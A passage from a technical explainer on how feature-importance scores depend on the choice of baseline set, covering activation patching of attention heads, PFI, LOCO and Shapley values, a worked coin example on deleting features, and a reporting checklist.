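- The strongest name mover scores 2.575 when denoised, the highest of all 144 heads, but only 0.294 when noised, which puts it twelfth. Four backup heads fall from between 4th and 12th place to between 15th and 128th.
- Nine heads that help to detect the repeated name rank between 2nd and 26th when noised, but between 19th and 139th when denoised. Restoring one of them has little effect while the other heads are still processing a sentence without a repetition.

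The effect of ablating a group of heads can even change sign depending on which other heads are already ablated. Ablating the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 if the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 if the circuit is already ablated.

Some common test cases don't reveal this problem. Researchers often check circuit-finding methods on small networks compiled from a known program, where the right answer is certain. In 99 of 129 such networks, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found virtually no interaction effect for any component. A method that looks reliable on these networks may still fail on a trained language model.

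### Scoring over other sets

Gong and colleagues search for backups by comparing two baseline sets. The analyst must already know the main components.

1. Remove a head from the intact network and measure how much the output changes.
2. Remove the known main components, then the same head, and measure the additional change.
3. Subtract the first change from the second.

With the three name movers as the known components, this score ranked a documented backup above another head 94.1% of the time. The best score from the intact network alone reached 66.5%, and step 2 alone reached 75.8%. Removing three other heads instead, with similar damage, gave only about 40% on average, so the method depends on removing the right components. Adding the heads the method found to an incomplete circuit lowered the incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24.

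However, the eight documented backups may not all be dormant. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of them had nearly the same effect on the logit difference with or without the name movers, while a fourth's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were gone. Gong and colleagues measure changes in the model's predictions for all possible next words, not just the two names, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

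Averaging over every combination is practical when there are few parts. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) computes Shapley values for the three inputs of an attention head. Each input is either clean or corrupted, so there are only eight combinations. For whole networks, *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) instead learns to rank heads by their joint effects. It corrupts sets of heads together, starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones.

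A patching experiment can also pin some later heads, holding them at their clean activations so that they can't compensate. Pinning makes patching more like restoring a feature in a table, where the other inputs stay as they are. In the indirect-object task, noising without pinning gave the backup name movers a score of 0.74 and the main name movers 0.14. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues averaged over different choices of pinned heads, the main name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

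They then compared rankings on three models and five tasks. In the table, the removal effect is the damage from corrupting the top heads, and the specific effect is that damage minus the damage to other tasks. All three measures give extra weight to small circuits, and higher scores are better.

| Ranking | Removal effect | Faithfulness | Specific effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of heads, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
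| Sets of heads, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Noising single heads | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Noising single heads, ignoring the sign | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

With one setting per model, scoring sets of heads was barely better than noising one head at a time. Keeping the sign of the noising scores made a much larger difference. The top row has an advantage because Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose its settings separately for each task and measure. Pinning every eligible head lowered all three measures on two of the models and improved only the specific effect on the third. The clearest practical gain was speed on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, where training took at most 16 minutes and noising every head took 97 minutes. Training was slower than noising on the two smaller models.

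## Choosing a baseline and reporting it

An analyst should choose the baseline set to suit the decision the score will inform. But in a study cited by Ewald and colleagues, practitioners mostly chose a method by superficial criteria, such as its year of publication or whether its output matched their intuition.

### Six purposes

| Purpose | Baseline set | Filling in | Refit? | Reason | Error to expect |
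|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find which inputs a fixed model uses | all other features, then smaller sets | marginal draws | no | only this input changes, so a nonzero score means the model responds to it | impossible rows distort scores; an input in use can score 0 |
| Decide whether one feature can go | all other features | none, or conditional draws for a first screening | yes | the other features will still be available | two copies both score 0 |
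| Decide whether a group can go | all features outside the group | the whole group from one other row, for a first screening | yes | members of the group can replace each other | false alarms before refitting; overlapping groups look alike |
| Find which variables carry information about the target | empty | none | yes, one small model per feature | no other feature can hide the information | coin B scores 0; mere proxies score well |
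| Find whether a variable adds to certain other measurements | those measurements | none, or conditional draws | yes, with and without the variable | the question names the set | the answer may not hold for other sets |
| Divide total performance among features | sets of every size, from random orders | conditional draws to describe the data, marginal draws to describe the model | usually no | the gains in each order add up to the total | copies share one credit; a positive score doesn't mean the feature is needed |

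Whether to refit depends on what the analyst wants to describe. Burk and colleagues distinguish a feature's importance to one fitted model, to a learning procedure, and in the process that generates the data. An audit of a deployed model concerns only that model. A decision to drop a feature concerns the learning procedure, because someone will have to retrain the model. A claim about the data-generating process requires the strongest learner available, because the best possible prediction is unknown.

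*Null importance* shows with an example that whether an analyst can remove a feature depends on which learner they will use afterwards. The target is X₁², and the data contain both X₁ and a second feature equal to X₁². The second feature adds no information to X₁, so a flexible learner can do without it. But a linear regression can't square its inputs, so its error rises when the analyst removes that feature.

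A Shapley value is not enough to make such a decision, because a feature that adds nothing when all the others are present can still get credit for what it adds to smaller baseline sets.

### What a score shows about association

Ewald and colleagues use the example of a doctor who has measured several biomarkers to understand a disease. The doctor might ask whether a biomarker is associated with the disease by itself, whether it is needed for the best prediction from all biomarkers, or whether a particular set of other biomarkers could replace it. Ewald and colleagues stress that each question needs a different score. The table summarises what they conclude from a nonzero score.

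| Nonzero score | The feature is associated with the target… | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| PFI | by itself | the feature is independent of the others once the target is known |
| LOCI | by itself | best possible models |
| Conditional feature importance | given all other features | correct conditional draws |
| LOCO | given all other features | best possible models |
| Gain over a chosen set, with refitting | given that set | best possible models |
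| Shapley value with conditional draws | given at least one set | best possible model |

"Best possible" means best as measured by squared error or cross-entropy. A score of 0 supports the opposite conclusion only if the loss is cross-entropy and the model is the best possible one. For PFI, the feature must also be independent of the others.

Independence between the features is not enough to meet the condition for PFI. Coin B is independent of A, C and D, and is unrelated to the target by itself, yet its PFI is 2. Once the target is known, coins B and C are no longer independent. For example, if Y is 4, the product BC must be +1, so the two coins match.

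For the bicycle data, Ewald and colleagues infer from LOCO that at least temperature, season, month, weekday, wind speed and the general weather situation are associated with rentals given all other features. This inference assumes that the random forest is close to the best possible model. They don't draw the same conclusion from PFI, since a feature can have a high PFI merely because it shares information with others. Their list leaves out humidity and the number of days since data collection began, although the paper's introduction places both among the top six features by LOCO.

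Ewald and colleagues left open whether conditional draws or refitting better measures what a feature adds to all the others. Reyero Lobo and colleagues' double robustness result supports using conditional draws to identify irrelevant features, but it assumes that no feature is an exact function of the rest. To measure association alone, both Ewald and colleagues and Burk and colleagues suggest that a direct test of independence may be more suitable than a one-feature model.

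None of these scores measures how changing a feature would affect the target. As Ewald and colleagues point out, a symptom can predict a disease well even though treating the symptom doesn't affect the disease. A feature can also score 0 even though changing it would change the target. In an example from *Null importance*, X determines M and M determines the target. X scores 0 when restored last because M is already known.

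### Deleting two coins

Suppose someone who records all five coins wants to stop recording two of them. The last scores are 0 for A and A′ and 1 for each of the others, so A and A′ seem the obvious choice. Deleting both would lose 4 of the 6 units. The following steps avoid the mistake:

1. Test the pair in the fitted model, f = 2A + BC + D. Replace A and A′ together with values from other rows and average the predictions. The prediction becomes BC + D, and the expected squared error rises from 0 to 4. This reveals the problem before any refitting.
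2. Delete only A′ and refit. The other four coins still predict the target perfectly, so nothing is lost.
3. Recompute the last scores. A now scores 4, while coin B, C and D still score 1 each.
4. Delete coin B, C or D. Any of them costs 1 unit.
5. Recompute the scores again. If coin B was the second deletion, C now scores 0, because it predicts nothing without coin B. It can go too, which leaves A and D with 5 of the 6 units.

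There are ten possible pairs, and none can be deleted without a loss:

| Deleted pair | Sum of last scores | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| A and A′ | 0 | 4 |
| A or A′, with coin B, C or D | 1 | 1 |
| coin B and C | 2 | 1 |
| D, with coin B or C | 2 | 2 |

The sum of the last scores is too low for the two copies and too high for the two coins that interact.

In step 1, both replacement values must come from the same row. With the split model, A + A′ + BC + D, shuffling the two columns as a pair raises the error by 8, while shuffling them separately raises it by only 6 because the two random values partly cancel.

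A low joint score is more informative than a high one. A model that receives shuffled values for a group is a predictor that doesn't use the group's true values. The best model without the group must do at least as well, so a good enough refit can't raise the error by more than the joint score, and may raise it by much less. If the data contained a second copy of A, perturbing A and A′ would still raise the error of f by 4, but a refitted model could use the second copy without any increase in error. Refitting is therefore necessary before rejecting a deletion. It is also necessary before adopting one, because the refitted model may be worse than the best model without the group. Arun and colleagues followed their joint tests at Pinterest with retraining and online tests.

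Features can also look important when tested separately but unimportant when tested together. In the model X₁ − X₂ with two identical features, each has a PFI of 2, but shuffling them together changes nothing. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) reports a similar result in simulations, where the group importance of two features with conflicting effects falls to zero as their correlation approaches 1. That paper measures importance by the size of the group's contribution to the predictions, not by the change in loss.

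Overlapping groups are harder to compare. *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (2026) tests a version of LOCO that combines many models, each trained on a small part of the data. The method scores a group using only the models that contain none of the group's features. In the simulation, three groups shared predictive features, and the method selected the same models for all three. The groups therefore received identical scores, even though each also had features of its own. An analyst who needs separate scores should define groups that don't overlap.

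### How many evaluations each design takes

An evaluation here means measuring the loss for one set of available features. It takes one fit if the model is refitted, or one pass over the data for each draw being averaged if the model is fixed.

| Design | Evaluations for p features | 12 features | 50 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| In isolation or last | p + 1 | 13 | 51 |
| Both | 2p + 2 | 26 | 102 |
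| Last, plus every pair removed together | p + 1 + p(p − 1)/2 | 79 | 1,276 |
| 20 random orders | 20p + 1 | 241 | 1,001 |
| All sets | 2^p | 4,096 | about 10¹⁵ |

Each random order adds about p evaluations. Scoring each feature both in isolation and last takes twice as many evaluations as scoring it in one position, but only about a tenth as many as 20 random orders. Features with a large gap between the two scores need closer study. To decide what to delete, an analyst can then test only the candidate groups, at one evaluation each. Random orders are worth the extra evaluations when the analyst wants to divide a total among the features or see how a score changes between those two positions.

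Repeating the analysis on several random splits of the data multiplies the number of model fits. Burk and colleagues cite recommendations of 10 to 25 splits for measuring how PFI varies with the training sample. With 15 splits and 12 features, PFI takes 15 fits and LOCO takes 195.

### What a report must state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist covering the question, method and evidence in studies that use additive attributions, which divide a model's output among its inputs. The checklist is not an agreed standard, and they designed it for explanations of single predictions. Their survey mostly excludes methods that score features across a whole data set, apart from SAGE.

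Much of the checklist applies to both kinds of score, but it has a gap that matters here. Its item on the "baseline" asks for the reference value. The closest it comes to the baseline set is an item on how the analyst samples sets of features. It also has no separate items for the loss function, refitting or the choice of evaluation rows, which a single prediction doesn't always require. A report on loss-based scores should state:

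1. **Subject:** the model, its training data, and whether the scores describe that model, the learning procedure or the data.
2. **Features:** what counts as one feature, and which features the analyst perturbed or removed together.
3. **Loss:** the loss function, the sign of the scores, and any rescaling.
4. **Baseline set:** the features that have their true values when the feature of interest is restored. For an average, this includes the number of orders, how the analyst drew them, and any weights or constraints.
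5. **Filling in:** constants, marginal draws or conditional draws, the method of sampling, and whether the loss comes from single draws or averaged predictions.
6. **Refitting:** whether the analyst trained new models, and whether each had its own tuning.
7. **Evaluation rows:** how many there are, and whether the model saw them in training. Ewald and colleagues cite work in which pure noise appeared important when researchers computed scores on training data.
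8. **Uncertainty:** the number of draws, fits and data splits, the random seeds, and any correction for testing many features.
9. **Checks:** scores over at least one other baseline set, and a joint test of any features proposed for deletion.
10. **Known problems:** for example, strongly correlated features or impossible rows.

The entries can be brief. In Sarpong and Commey's example of a credit-risk model with 14 columns, the report identifies the 1,000 reference rows and includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. In the coin example, one sentence would be enough to say that the scores are increases in squared error over a baseline set of all other coins, with a new model for each deletion.

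The checklist also includes checking whether scores change when the analyst randomises the model or its training labels. Ewald and colleagues describe a comparable check called PIMP. The analyst shuffles the target, trains a new model, computes the scores, and repeats this many times. Scores from the original target should differ clearly from those obtained with shuffled targets.

A small p-value does not replace these checks. Burk and colleagues demonstrate their software on simulated data where the target is 2x₁ + x₃ plus noise, and x₄ is irrelevant and independent of the other features. LOCO gives x₄ a score of 0.004, compared with 0.75 for x₁, but the p-value for x₄ is about 2 × 10⁻³³, even after correction for testing several features. The test compares two particular random forests, and the one without x₄ can be slightly worse for reasons unrelated to any information in x₄. Researchers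 should therefore repeat the fits and report each score along with its p-value.

Testing whether a score is exactly 0 is also difficult because, as Reyero Lobo and colleagues explain, the usual normal approximation fails when the true score is 0. Confidence intervals therefore need a correction. On breast cancer data, a conservative correction found no important features. The researchers' own test, which compares the losses row by row, found some and kept false positives under control for an irrelevant feature they added.

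When two reports disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both explain the same output with the same features, then comparing their value functions and reference values, and then measuring the approximation error in each. For loss-based scores, the baseline set also needs checking, because changing it alone can reverse a ranking, as it does for A and D.
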